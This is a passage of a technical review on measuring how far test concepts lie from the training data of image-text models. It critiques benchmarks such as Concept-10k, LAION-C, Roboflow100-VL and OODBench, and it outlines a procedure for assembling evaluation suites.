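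| Model and training images | Seen classes | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, all | 75.8% | 67.9% | 63.1% | 59.0% | 58.1% | 52.0% |
| CLIP, all | 73.4% | 69.8% | 66.4% | 63.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-50, one | 45.0% | 25.9% | 18.7% | 16.7% | 15.1% | 12.2% |
| CLIP, one | 22.9% | 22.7% | 19.4% | 19.0% | 18.6% | 15.9% |

Sariyildiz and colleagues report that the accuracy of all 31 models they tested falls steadily with distance, although CLIP's rises slightly from level 3 to level 4. With one image per concept, the ResNet-50 loses 19 points between the seen classes and the nearest unseen ones, while CLIP loses almost nothing. We would expect this if accuracy depends on distance from a model's own training set, since the ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet's labels and CLIP was not.

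CLIP's decline over the remaining levels is harder to explain. With all the training images, it loses 13.1 points between levels 1 and 5, compared with 15.9 for the ResNet-50. The levels measure distance from ImageNet, whereas CLIP's 400 million training pairs may well include many of the "unseen" concepts, as Sariyildiz and colleagues warn. CLIP may decline because the more distant concepts are rarer on the web or harder to tell apart.

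The way the levels were made could cause the second problem. If two concepts have nothing below them in the hierarchy, their Lin similarity depends only on the size of their smallest shared category. When a whole branch of WordNet contains no ImageNet class, every such concept in the branch gets the same similarity to its nearest seen class. These concepts end up together in the ranking, so a distant level can contain many close relatives that a classifier easily confuses.

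A control experiment suggests that distance still has an effect of its own. Sariyildiz and colleagues compared the frozen ResNet-50 with a version fine-tuned on each level. The frozen features fell further behind at greater distances, meaning they were less useful for concepts unlike ImageNet's. Greater difficulty alone should not have widened the gap in any regular way, because both versions had to choose among the same concepts.

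Some "unseen" concepts had appeared in ImageNet's training pictures without being labelled. A distance based on class names can't detect this.

### Embeddings of names

An embedding can represent any name, including one that WordNet lacks. If t(a) and t(b) are the text embeddings of two concepts, their distance is

d(a, b) = 1 − cos(t(a), t(b))

Sariyildiz and colleagues tried this with a word2vec model trained on Wikipedia. Word2vec learns word embeddings from which words occur near each other. They embedded each concept's name and short description, then sorted the same 5,000 concepts into five new levels. The ResNet-50's accuracy fell less steeply than it had with Lin similarity, especially from level 3 onwards.

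They suggest that WordNet, which experts built by hand, captures semantic similarity better. That may be true, but a steeper fall in accuracy supports it only if we already assume that distance lowers accuracy. Lin similarity could also have produced the steeper fall by putting closely related concepts in the same level.

Text embeddings capture some of the associations that WordNet misses, such as the one between horses and saddles. But words used together don't always name similar things. A single embedding also mixes the meanings of a word like "crane" unless the word is embedded with a description.

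Using CLIP's own text encoder would make the measure circular. LAION-Beyond showed that OpenCLIP often can't match an unfamiliar name to a picture, so its text embedding of that name is probably unreliable. A distance based on such embeddings would partly measure how well the model had learned the name, which is what the evaluator wants to predict. An encoder trained only on text is safer. But names that are rare in text are probably rare in captions too, so the evaluator still has to check that the distance doesn't just reflect how often a name appears.

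### Distances based on images

Other measures compare concepts by their pictures. *A Visual Distance for WordNet* (2018) represents each WordNet concept by a neural network's responses to ImageNet photographs of that concept, and measures the distance between these representations. This distance reflects what concepts look like, so it may put a rope close to a snake.

Meaning and appearance are hard to separate because related things often look alike. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) uses distances through the lowest common ancestor in WordNet to predict how well models generalise. When it replaced WordNet with a hierarchy made by clustering image features, the correlation with performance was about as strong. A WordNet distance may therefore predict performance because it tracks appearance rather than meaning.

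The choice of measure can also change the result. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from photographs of other classes. They tested how accuracy changed with the distance between the object's class and the background's original class. Measuring this distance poses the same problem as measuring distance from training data.

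One measure of semantic distance uses the final layer of ten ImageNet classifiers, which has a list of weights for each class. The distance between two classes is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their weights. These distances are rescaled, then averaged over the classifiers. For all 35 models tested, including CLIP, accuracy fell as distance increased, by about 9 to 19 points from the closest pairs of classes to the most distant.

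Since some of the tested models had also supplied the distances, Bersch and colleagues repeated the analysis with classifiers built on three independently trained image encoders, and accuracy again fell as distance increased. But when they measured distance with WordNet or CLIP's text embeddings, the curves had different shapes, even though the images and the models' answers were the same in every case. They conclude that the decline reflects how visual classifiers arrange classes and would not appear with just any semantic measure. Anyone reporting that accuracy falls with "semantic distance" therefore needs to specify the measure and show results for a different kind.

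### Distances between whole collections

The measures so far compare concepts. Others compare two collections of embeddings and give one number for the pair. The best known is the Fréchet distance, which summarises each collection by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ (how much the embeddings spread, and in which directions):

F = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. If each embedding were a single number, with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the formula would reduce to

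F = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

Suppose the training embeddings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. A test set with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 has a Fréchet distance of (3 − 1)², or 4. Another with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3 has a distance of 2², also 4. The first test set is concentrated in the middle of the training data, while the second has shifted away from it.

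That's a serious flaw for judging zero-shot scores. A test set of only birds could be far from LAION-400M simply because LAION also contains cars, kitchens and book covers, even if LAION has plenty of pictures of every kind of bird in the test. The distance is more informative for comparing two test sets that have similar subjects but differ in something else. Li and colleagues used it this way, with a CLIP-trained encoder, to check that LAION-C's distortions are further from LAION than ImageNet-C's.

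Optimal transport keeps more detail. It treats the test set as a pile of earth and finds the cheapest way to move it into the shape of the training set:

T = the minimum of Σᵢⱼ γᵢⱼ × d(i, j)

The distance between test concept i and training concept j is d(i, j), and γᵢⱼ is the share of the total mass that moves from i to j. The amounts leaving each test concept must add up to its share of the test set, and the amounts arriving at each training concept must add up to its share of the training data. The distances can come from WordNet, so the method can compare collections by meaning without image embeddings.

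Optimal transport, though, counts a difference in proportions as distance, even when every test concept is in the training data. If the test set is half beagles and half teapots, the training data is 90% beagles and 10% teapots, and the distance between the two concepts is 1, the plan has to turn 40% of the test set from teapots into beagles, so T is 0.4.

If we drop the requirement to match the training data's proportions, we can pair each test concept with its nearest training concept, and T becomes the average distance between them, which is 0 in this example. This is usually closer to what an evaluator wants to know, and it is much easier to compute for hundreds of millions of images.

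Each of these numbers needs a baseline. Lin and colleagues set one for a related measure, maximum mean discrepancy, which is the distance between two collections' averages after a mathematical transformation of the data. They calculated the discrepancy for many random splits of one collection, and treated two collections as equivalent only if the discrepancy between them was below the 95th percentile of those values. The same comparison would show whether a Fréchet distance is larger than sampling alone would produce.

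A single distance value for each test set can't show which of its concepts are far from the training data, even with a baseline. An evaluator with 27 test sets would have only 27 data points for separating the effects of distance, frequency and other factors.

### When the tested model defines the distance

Studies from 2025 and 2026 that measure semantic distance between test and training data for image-text models are hard to find. The closest examples don't measure how far each test concept is in meaning from the model's own pretraining data, and several use CLIP to make their measurements.

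One of these is OODConceptBench, which Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, built from images of 560 concepts, including fictional things and culturally specific ones. For each image they calculated

S = 1 − the highest cosine similarity between the image and any entry in a reference set

CLIP ViT-B/32 produced the embeddings. One reference set was based on standard ImageNet and another on the full edition. Removing images too close to either set left 30,752 images. The harder part of the benchmark consists of the 14,285 images with the lowest CLIP similarity to their own concept's name.

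All 37 models that Luo and colleagues tested recognised a smaller share of the harder images. This was almost guaranteed for the CLIP model used to choose those images. The other models' results show that image-text models tend to have difficulty with the same images, but the reason may be poor image quality, an ambiguous name or a small object. The reference sets are also unsuitable for measuring distance from training data, because the tested models were trained on web collections.

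Luo and colleagues define a concept as OOD for a model if the similarity between the image and the concept's name is too low for the model to count as recognising it. By that definition, models always fail on OOD concepts, so these failures can't be evidence about generalisation.

OODBench has a milder version of this problem. Lin and colleagues label an image-category pair as OOD if CLIP or BLIP-2 gives it a low score or ranks another category higher. The models they tested were mostly 20 to 30 points less accurate on the pairs that both CLIP and BLIP-2 flagged. Lin and colleagues also looked for matching pairs in the training data of open models and considered the overlap negligible. That check depends less on the scores, but finding few matching pairs doesn't show how far the concepts are in meaning from those in the training data.

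An evaluator can make the test less circular by measuring distance with WordNet or a text-only encoder instead of the image-text model being tested. If only CLIP-based distances predict CLIP's accuracy, those distances probably reflect CLIP's own errors.

### Closeness among the answer options

Adding "foxhound" to the answer options makes an otterhound harder to pick out without changing its distance from the training data. Closeness to the nearest wrong answer therefore needs its own measure:

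closeness(c) = the highest similarity between c and any other answer option

Some measures presented as distances from the training data mostly capture this. Brahma, Roy and Biswas (2025), in *Prompt Tuning Vision Language Models with Margin Regularizer for Few-Shot Learning*, wanted to estimate how far a test is from CLIP's unpublished training data. They calculated the average distance between the text embeddings of different classes, m_T, and between the average image embeddings of different classes, m_V, then combined them:

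difference = 1/m_T + 1/m_V − 2

For EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, m_T is 0.588 and m_V is 0.627, so the difference is about 1.30. For mini-ImageNet, the classes are further apart and the difference is only 0.15. Across nine datasets, the correlation between this difference and CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was −0.713.

Three of the nine datasets had placeholder class names, so Brahma and colleagues set m_T to 0.1 for them, and these three had by far the largest differences. Without them the correlation is stronger, about −0.94, but is based on only six datasets. The formula doesn't use any training data. Two hundred bird species would have closely spaced embeddings even if CLIP had seen a million pictures of each. The embeddings also come from CLIP itself, so the formula measures how well CLIP separates the classes, which unsurprisingly predicts how well CLIP classifies them.

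Vorster, Maniparambil and colleagues (2026), in *Underrepresented in Foundation Model Pretraining Data?*, test the answer options more directly. Their method predicts a model's accuracy on a new dataset from one labelled image per class:

1. Have a language model, GPT-5-Nano, write a correct caption for the image.
2. Have it write five wrong captions, describing other classes in the dataset that might be confused with the right one.
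3. Calculate the image's CLIP similarity to all six captions, and to six plain prompts of the form "a photo of …", one with the right class and five with other classes chosen at random.
4. Use a linear regression, fitted on 11 other datasets, to turn these twelve similarities into a predicted accuracy.

The researchers tried this on a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, with five datasets that they hadn't used in the regression.

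| Dataset | Actual accuracy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| African Food | 38.2% | 41.2% |
| Beans | 39.8% | 26.1% |
| Caltech101 | 89.3% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 76.4% |
| Food-101 | 83.8% | 74.4% |

The correlation of 0.96 makes the estimates look better than they are, because the actual accuracies fall into two groups, two near 39% and three between 84% and 92%. A predictor that gave one value to the whole low group and a higher one to the whole high group would have a correlation of 0.99. The typical error (root mean square) of 10.4 points is more useful. With the plain prompts alone, the correlation was 0.95 but the error rose to 15.0 points, so the generated captions seem to improve the estimate, though this is based on only five datasets.

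Generating the captions for African Food's six classes cost $0.006 and took less than 90 seconds, so the method could help someone decide whether a larger labelled test set is worth collecting.

Vorster and colleagues also describe their method as a way to probe how the frequency of concepts in hidden training data affects a model, but this claim is less convincing. In the Beans task, a model sorts photographs of bean leaves into three classes of healthy or diseased plants, and the CLIP model scores only about 6 points above guessing. Bean leaves are ordinary objects, but their diseases are easy to confuse, so the low score could come from missing training examples, very similar classes, or both. This model's training data, LAION-400M, is public, so the researchers could have compared their predictions with concept counts, but they didn't.

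### An audit with matched groups

With a public training set, an evaluator can check whether semantic distance predicts anything that similarity, frequency and the answer options don't:

1. For each test image, find the perceptual similarity of the nearest training image.
2. For each test concept, count the matching training pairs.
3. Calculate each concept's distance from its nearest well-represented neighbour, using WordNet or a text-only encoder.
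4. Calculate its closeness to the nearest wrong answer, also without the tested model.
5. Choose cut-offs for all four quantities before looking at the accuracies.
6. Compare near and far concepts only within groups that match on the other quantities.

The table shows invented results for 2,000 test images, 1,000 of near concepts and 1,000 of far concepts. It includes two versions of the far-concept results, A and B.

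| Concept frequency and image similarity | Near: correct / images | Far: images | Far: correct, A | Far: correct, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| common, high | 400 / 500 (80%) | 100 | 80 (80%) | 74 (74%) |
| common, low | 130 / 200 (65%) | 200 | 130 (65%) | 114 (57%) |
| rare, high | 120 / 200 (60%) | 200 | 120 (60%) | 100 (50%) |
| rare, low | 40 / 100 (40%) | 500 | 200 (40%) | 150 (30%) |
| total | 690 / 1,000 (69%) | 1,000 | 530 (53%) | 438 (43.8%) |

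In version A, accuracy is 16 points lower on far concepts than on near ones, entirely because half of the far images are in the hardest row, compared with a tenth of the near ones. Within each row, near and far concepts have the same accuracy, so the gap is not evidence that distance affects accuracy.

In version B, the overall gap is 25.2 points, and far concepts do worse in every row. To find how much of the gap remains after matching, take the difference in each row and weight it by that row's share of the far images:

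matched gap = Σ (row's share of far images) × (near accuracy − far accuracy)

This gives 0.1 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 10, or 9.2 points. The other 16 points again come from the mix of rows.

The remaining 9.2 points could still come from the answer options. Suppose the evaluator splits the bottom row of version B by whether any wrong answer is close to the right one.

| Nearest wrong answer | Near: correct / images | Far: correct / images |
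|---|---|---|
| distant | 36 / 80 (45%) | 90 / 200 (45%) |
| close | 4 / 20 (20%) | 60 / 300 (20%) |
| both | 40 / 100 (40%) | 150 / 500 (30%) |

The 10-point difference in this row disappears after the split. Concepts far from the training data more often had to be distinguished from a close alternative, and distance itself made no difference. The case for a real distance effect would be much stronger if the gap had remained in every row.

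Real data would be noisier. The precision of the comparison depends more on the number of concepts than on the number of images, because all the images of one concept share its distance and frequency. Suppose accuracy varies between concepts with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 20 near and 20 far concepts in one row, the standard error of the difference is 25 × √(2/20), or about 8 points, so chance could easily produce a 10-point gap. With 200 of each, the standard error is 2.5 points.

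Some rows may also have no near concepts, or no far ones, and then there is nothing to compare. Broad groups can hide differences too, since the far concepts labelled "rare" may be rarer than the near ones. A regression on single concepts avoids grouping:

logit(accuracy) = b₀ + b₁ log₁₀(n + 1) + b₂ × similarity + b₃ × closeness + b₄ × distance

where n is the concept's frequency. The evaluator fits this with and without the last term, then checks which version better predicts accuracy on concepts left out of the fit. If the distance term doesn't improve the predictions, frequency and the other quantities already contain whatever it could contribute.

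Matching on image similarity can also remove part of the real effect of distance. A concept far from everything in the training data usually has few similar training images, and this may be part of why distance makes it hard. It therefore makes sense to report the gap both with and without matching.

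## Choosing a wider set of test tasks

An audit of concept frequency and semantic distance can only explain scores on the tests an evaluator chose to run. If those tests use only ordinary photographs of everyday objects, even a careful audit won't show how the model handles X-rays or photographs of rubbish in a sorting plant.

### How little the usual tests cover

ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and the part of ObjectNet that is usually used reuse ImageNet's classes, so none of them tests whether a model can name diseases or festivals. Many popular tests also share a source of images. The images in ImageNetV2, Country211 and COCO, and most of those in ImageNet-R, come from Flickr. LVIS, which includes many rarer kinds of object, adds new labels to COCO's photographs.

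*Concept-pedia* (Ghonim, Bejgu and colleagues, 2025) measures this narrowness using 29 broad categories, such as animals, food, events and laws. ImageNet's 1,000 classes fall into 11 of these categories, and only six of those have more than four classes. ImageNet and 28 other common tests, including those that CLIP's developers used, together cover 18 categories. Nine of the tests cover a single category each, such as birds, cars or aircraft.

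### Ten thousand concepts from Wikipedia

To test the missing categories, Ghonim and colleagues built Concept-10k from the pictures in English Wikipedia:

1. Take the things that each picture's caption links to. If the caption mentions something without a link, look for the link in the rest of the article.
2. Replace each named thing with its kind, so that the Colosseum becomes an amphitheatre.
3. Keep captions with only one concept, and for each concept choose the five pictures with the shortest captions.
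4. Drop any concept that includes another one on the list. "Car" goes if "race car" is there.
5. Have two linguists check that each picture shows its concept.

The resulting test set has 9,837 concepts in 28 categories. The table compares accuracy on this set with accuracy on ImageNet. SigLIP is similar to CLIP but uses a different training loss.

| Model | ImageNet | Concept-10k |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base | 68.3% | 22.0% |
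| CLIP, large | 75.5% | 26.7% |
| SigLIP, base | 76.2% | 31.1% |
| SigLIP, large | 80.5% | 36.1% |
| SigLIP, SO400M | 83.2% | 40.3% |

Ghonim and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the greater variety of concepts. As a control, they collected Wikipedia pictures of ImageNet's own classes, and the large SigLIP model's accuracy fell only from 87.6% to 83.0%. New pictures alone therefore don't seem to cause much of the drop.

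But the control doesn't address the length of the list of answers, which is almost ten times as long for Concept-10k as for ImageNet. Suppose that each wrong answer has the same small chance q of beating the right one, independently of the others. Then

accuracy = (1 − q)^(number of wrong answers)

An accuracy of 83.2% with 999 wrong answers gives a q of about 0.00018. With 9,836 wrong answers, the same q would give an accuracy of about 16%, far below the best model's 40.3%. The assumption is too pessimistic, since errors cluster on hard pictures, but the calculation shows that the longer list could account for the whole drop. A fairer comparison would draw 1,000 concepts at random from Concept-10k, use only those as possible answers, and repeat this many times.

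The results by category also suggest that new categories aren't the only problem. The best model gets 69.2% on animals and 59.7% on food, but only 41.3% on artefacts, which ImageNet covers more heavily than anything else. It gets 19.2% on laws. Some of the abstract labels may be unfair. The larger collection behind the test includes concepts such as "necessity" and "approximation", and a picture of either could reasonably have several other names.

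Concept-10k is more convincing as evidence that progress on ImageNet needn't carry over to other concepts. When the researchers fine-tuned the large SigLIP model on the full edition of ImageNet, its accuracy on the standard ImageNet test rose from 80.5% to 81.2%, but its Concept-10k accuracy fell from 36.1% to 32.6%. Fine-tuning on their own Wikipedia data instead lowered ImageNet accuracy to 79.3% and raised Concept-10k accuracy to 41.9%. The list of answers stayed the same, so its length can't explain these changes.

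### Broad suites and their averages

Researchers have long combined many tests to avoid relying on one. The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), which Google researchers released in 2019, has 19 tasks. Besides ordinary photographs, it includes satellite and medical images and tasks such as counting objects or judging distances. Its standard version allows 1,000 labelled examples per task, so it wasn't designed for zero-shot classification.

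WILDS, from 2020, added distribution shifts that occur in real use. Its ten datasets take their training and test data from different hospitals, wildlife cameras, regions or periods. Each shift is relative to the dataset's own training data, so a test hospital that is new to a model trained on WILDS isn't necessarily new to one trained on the web.

The 2023 DataComp suite has 38 zero-shot tasks, many from VTAB, WILDS and the ImageNet family. Its purpose is to compare training datasets, and researchers often summarise the results as one average.

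An average over 38 tasks changes little when a model does much worse on one of them. If a model's accuracy on tumour images falls by 38 points and nothing else changes, the average falls by one point. ImageNet and related datasets also make up seven of the 38 tasks, so the average gives far more weight to their classes than to tumours.

Tasks with few answers distort the average in another way. An accuracy of 60% is poor on PatchCamelyon, a tumour test with two possible answers, but impressive on Country211, which has 211. One correction is

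adjusted score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

which gives 20% for PatchCamelyon and about 60% for Country211.

Totals can hide changes within a single task too. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on pictures with added damage such as blur. Mild damage sometimes raised accuracy because unstable wrong answers happened to become right. If 5 of 100 answers change from right to wrong and 6 change from wrong to right, accuracy rises by one percentage point even though 11 answers have changed. The researchers therefore tracked originally right and originally wrong answers separately. They chose pictures on which damage affects predictions, so the size of these effects doesn't carry over to ordinary pictures.

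### LAION-C and its artificial distortions

Broad suites reuse older tests, many of which contain material that is common on the web. Li and colleagues made LAION-C with distortions that should be rare even there. They took 4,368 of ImageNet's validation photographs, grouped into 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and tool, and applied six distortions at five strengths to each, making 131,040 pictures.

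They also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. Each person saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The last two columns of the table are for a large CLIP image encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet, before and after further training on photographs with the same distortions.

| Distortion | Best human | Best model | CLIP encoder, before | CLIP encoder, after |
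|---|---|---|---|---|
| mosaic of small pictures | 58.0% | 53.6% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| digital glitches | 78.7% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| redrawn as vertical lines | 55.3% | 58.2% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| checkerboard of light and dark | 63.4% | 98.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| covered with geometric shapes | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| covered with small picture patches | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |

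The top model averaged 67.5%, against 55.2% for the best humans and 47.0% for the average human. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people at handling unfamiliar distortions. That is right on average, but not for every distortion. On mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, the top model averaged 57.7% and the best humans 64.0%. On the other distortions, the model averaged 77.2% and the best humans 46.5%.

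The shapes and patches cover between about 62% and 93% of the object. Li and colleagues suggest that models may recognise such pictures from what remains of the background. The top model may also recognise them because it was trained partly to fill in hidden parts of images, which would make covered objects less new to it than calling them "unfamiliar" suggests. Each person seems to have seen only two of the six distortions, in which case the "best human" average combines results from several people.

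The researchers argue from two measurements that LAION-C is more OOD for LAION than ImageNet-C is. Models did much worse on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes, and the Fréchet distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C.

The poor accuracy is weak evidence, because images can be hard to classify for many reasons. Even a model trained on a million dark photographs could not classify one taken in complete darkness. The Fréchet distance is more direct evidence, but without the distance for the undistorted photographs, it is hard to know how much of the distance of 70 comes from the choice of 16 classes.

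The training experiment, which the researchers ran to show that the test is solvable, provides more evidence about the effect of unfamiliarity. After training on vertical lines, the CLIP encoder's accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, so the pictures kept most of the necessary information, but the model hadn't learned to use it. On the patches it reached only 67.4%, which suggests that many of those pictures are hard because too little of the object is visible.

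LAION-C tests models on odd distortions, such as turning a photo of a dog into a mosaic of other photographs. Cameras don't do this, so the test is useful only if coping with such distortions predicts coping with unexpected images in real use. Li and colleagues call the test a proxy for unseen challenges but don't check it against any. They compare 40 models' rankings on LAION-C and ImageNet-C and find a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.66. If there are no ties, the two tests agree on which of two models is better about 83% of the time. LAION-C therefore adds some information about which models are robust, but its ranking overlaps considerably with ImageNet-C's.

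LAION-C's results also provide little evidence about zero-shot classification, because nearly all the tested models, including those that began as CLIP, had further training on ImageNet's labels. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which chose from a written list of the 16 classes, scored 54.1% and 50.2%. Both models are from 2024, and published scores for their successors are hard to find.

Later work on distorted pictures supports giving separate results for each distortion. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports that models' weaknesses depend on the family of distortion, and that larger models aren't necessarily more robust.

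### Unusual objects and images in Roboflow100-VL

LAION-C changes photographs of common things. *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) instead collects 100 real datasets of less common objects and kinds of image, including X-rays, thermal pictures and aerial views. The datasets come from Roboflow Universe, where people share datasets made for practical projects. The researchers started with the most popular ones, removed those with common classes, and spent 1,693 hours checking and preparing the rest. Its 564 classes include types of liver damage, finger joints, kinds of plastic, and a "block" as opposed to a "set" in volleyball.

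The task is object detection, which means drawing a box around every object of a named class. To judge a box, the evaluator calculates its overlap with the correct one:

overlap = (area that both boxes share) / (area that either box covers)

Suppose both boxes are 10 by 10, but the model's box is 2 units too far to the right. They share 80 square units and together cover 120, so the overlap is 0.67. The usual score, mean average precision (mAP), uses ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, and this box counts as correct at four of them. For each threshold and class, average precision reflects how many of the model's boxes are correct and how many of the objects the model finds. mAP is the mean of these values, usually given out of 100. A score of 50 can be very good, so it shouldn't be read like classification accuracy.

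In the table, GroundingDINO is a specialised detector that takes class names as text. YOLOv8n is a small conventional detector trained on each dataset's full set of labels, so its scores show roughly what is achievable.

| Model | Aerial | Plants and animals | Industrial | Medical | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, names only | 8.4 | 22.4 | 9.7 | 3.5 | 13.3 |
| GroundingDINO, names only | 21.8 | 28.2 | 10.3 | 2.1 | 15.7 |
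| GroundingDINO, ten examples per class | 31.8 | 40.8 | 37.5 | 17.9 | 33.3 |
| YOLOv8n, all labels | 49.5 | 53.3 | 64.0 | 49.2 | 54.9 |

The most informative results are on medical images, where GroundingDINO, given only names, scores 2.1, compared with 28.2 on plants and animals. The medical tasks aren't much harder in themselves, since the small detector, with full training, does almost as well on them as on plants and animals.

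That failure could come from unfamiliar images, unfamiliar names or both. The researchers deliberately chose datasets in which class names alone aren't enough, including some with acronyms and ambiguous words. A model may recognise a finger joint but not know that "DIP" refers to one. *SAM 3* (2025), which presents a model that finds everything a phrase describes, attributes a gap in the model's zero-shot results on Roboflow100-VL to specialised prompts. After fine-tuning, the model overtook leading methods. Anyone using such a test to study unfamiliar images should therefore add a version that replaces the original names with plain descriptions.

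Robicheaux and colleagues contrast these results with ODinW-13, an older set of 13 detection tasks from the same site, on which GroundingDINO scores 49.2. They also found that some published ODinW-13 scores came from an easier procedure in which the model is told which classes are in each picture. When Qwen2.5-VL, a model that writes answers about images, was given the full list of classes instead, its score fell from 43.1 to 30.9. ODinW-13 is still used for newer models, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives a score of 48.6, using the full list, for the largest model in that family.

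*DetPO* (Gare, Peri and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results on a 20-dataset subset of Roboflow100-VL. Gemini 3 Pro scores 21.9 from class names alone, compared with the 15.5 that Robicheaux and colleagues measured for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Refining the prompts with ten labelled examples per class raises this to 26.4, but the score on medical images is still only 3.9.

Other methods learn far more from the same number of examples. The winning team in a 2025 competition on these 20 datasets used ten labelled examples per class to adapt a specialised detector and scored 50.1 overall and 42.8 on medical images. The low zero-shot scores therefore don't mean these images are too hard for current methods. Gemini 3 Pro predates the strongest models of late 2026, so its results are better evidence of where failures occur than of how well the best systems now perform.

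Testing even one kind of image takes several datasets. SAM 3 scores 32.3 on the aerial datasets in the 20-dataset subset, but *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) reports a score of only 11.7 on DIOR, another set of aerial and satellite images. *OVEarth-Bench* (2026), which tests a much wider vocabulary on images of the Earth, also reports low scores. For searches by class name, the best model reached an F1 of 24.5%, which combines the share of boxes that are correct with the share of objects found.

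It is unclear whether Roboflow100-VL is unfamiliar to web-trained models. Robicheaux and colleagues chose datasets unlike COCO and a few other collections commonly used to train detectors, but those collections are far smaller than a web crawl. The chosen datasets were originally public, so Gemini's developers may have trained on some of them. Newer Gemini models do better on the benchmark, and the researchers interpret this as real progress, but exposure to the data would also improve the results.

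### OODBench and the problem of selecting failures

Robicheaux and colleagues relied mostly on human judgement to choose difficult material, whereas Lin and colleagues filled OODBench with image-object pairs that CLIP or BLIP-2 matched poorly. The images come from COCO, LVIS and two collections of street scenes, so most of the objects are ordinary, such as people and vehicles. For each pair, models answer whether the image contains the object and, separately, whether it does not, so guessing gives 50%.

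| Model | Ordinary pairs | One filter model failed | Both filter models failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7% | 73.0% | 66.8% |

Asking for step-by-step analysis raised Gemini's accuracy on the hardest pairs to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's. All of these models are now old.

Selecting items that one model gets wrong will lower the scores of any model with similar weaknesses, so the drops may not reflect a failure to generalise. Suppose models A and B each get 80% of 1,000 items right, and 100 of the 200 items each model gets wrong are the same. On a test made up of A's 200 failures, B would score 50%.

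| Test items | A's accuracy | B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| all 1,000 | 80% | 80% |
| the 200 that A got wrong | 0% | 50% |
| the 200 that B got wrong | 50% | 0% |

Neither model is better than the other, and the calculation used no information about how the items relate to the training data. ImageNet-A has the same bias because it was built from images that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

To test whether the selection depended on particular filters, Lin and colleagues replaced CLIP and BLIP-2 with two other models. The tested models' accuracy changed by at most about 2 points. This shows that the selection doesn't depend on one model's quirks. But all four filters learned to match images with text, so they may share weaknesses, such as missing small or partly hidden objects. Such objects, like a distant traffic light, are hard to see however many examples a model trained on.

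How they chose the number of filters is more worrying. Accuracy was highest with one filter, lowest with two, and higher again with three or four. The researchers chose two because they took the lowest scores to mean that the items were closest to what is OOD for the tested models. By that reasoning, a harder test is always a more OOD one. OODBench is a useful collection of objects that models overlook, which a driving company might well want, but it isn't good evidence about generalisation beyond the training data.

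### How public tests lose their value

A test that is unfamiliar when it appears may become familiar later, because developers can train on its images or on other images made in a similar way. Li and colleagues cite earlier research showing that some training methods seemed to improve robustness on ImageNet-C because they altered pictures in much the same way as the test does.

LAION-C's own training experiment shows how large this effect can be. Training on the six distortions raised the CLIP encoder's average from 57% to 88%. The training photographs were different from the test photographs, so a search for copied test images would have found nothing. Li and colleagues ask others not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, but the methods for producing the distortions are public, and similar pictures could also spread across the web by accident.

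### A procedure for selecting tests

No published suite can fit every use, so an evaluator usually has to assemble one. Suppose a farm-advice service wants a model that identifies crop pests in pictures farmers send in.

1. State the intended use. Write down who will supply the pictures, which answers the model may choose from, and which mistakes are costly. Name the pretraining data, or record that it is unknown.
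2. Start with a baseline of ordinary cases, then change the style, concept, combination and type of image separately. If rare pests appear only in drawings, a low score can't show whether the pest or the drawing caused it.
3. For each change, include some tasks near the training data and some far from it. Use image searches, concept counts and semantic distance where the data is public, and choose the tasks before looking at any model's accuracy. Tests built for rare or missing names, such as Let It Wag! and LAION-Beyond, can supply some of the far concepts.
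4. Keep the number of possible answers the same across tasks, with similarly close alternatives.
5. Find out what is achievable, by testing pest experts or a model trained on labelled examples of the task.
6. Report every task with its chance level, its achievable score and a confidence interval. An average can go alongside these results but shouldn't replace them.
7. Keep some items private.

For the farm service, the plan might look like this. The "near" and "far" entries are guesses that step 3 would have to confirm.

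| What changes | Nearer the training data | Further from it |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | phone photographs of common pests | – |
| style | colour plates from field guides | farmers' rough pencil sketches |
| concept | rare relatives of common pests | rare pests with no well-known relatives |
| combination | common pests on a crop they sometimes attack | common pests on a crop they almost never attack |
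| type of image | close-ups through a macro lens | microscope or thermal images |

The rarest cases in the table may hardly matter to the service. If farmers never send thermal images, that task can show how far the model generalises, but it shouldn't decide which model the service buys. Common pests in phone photographs should matter more to that choice, because they are most of what the model will have to handle. They are probably well represented in web data, though, so a high score on them is weak evidence of generalisation.

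Private items should be new pictures, made by the same method as the public ones and never put online. Testing a company's model over the internet sends the pictures to that company, so it makes sense to hold back a fresh batch for each later model.

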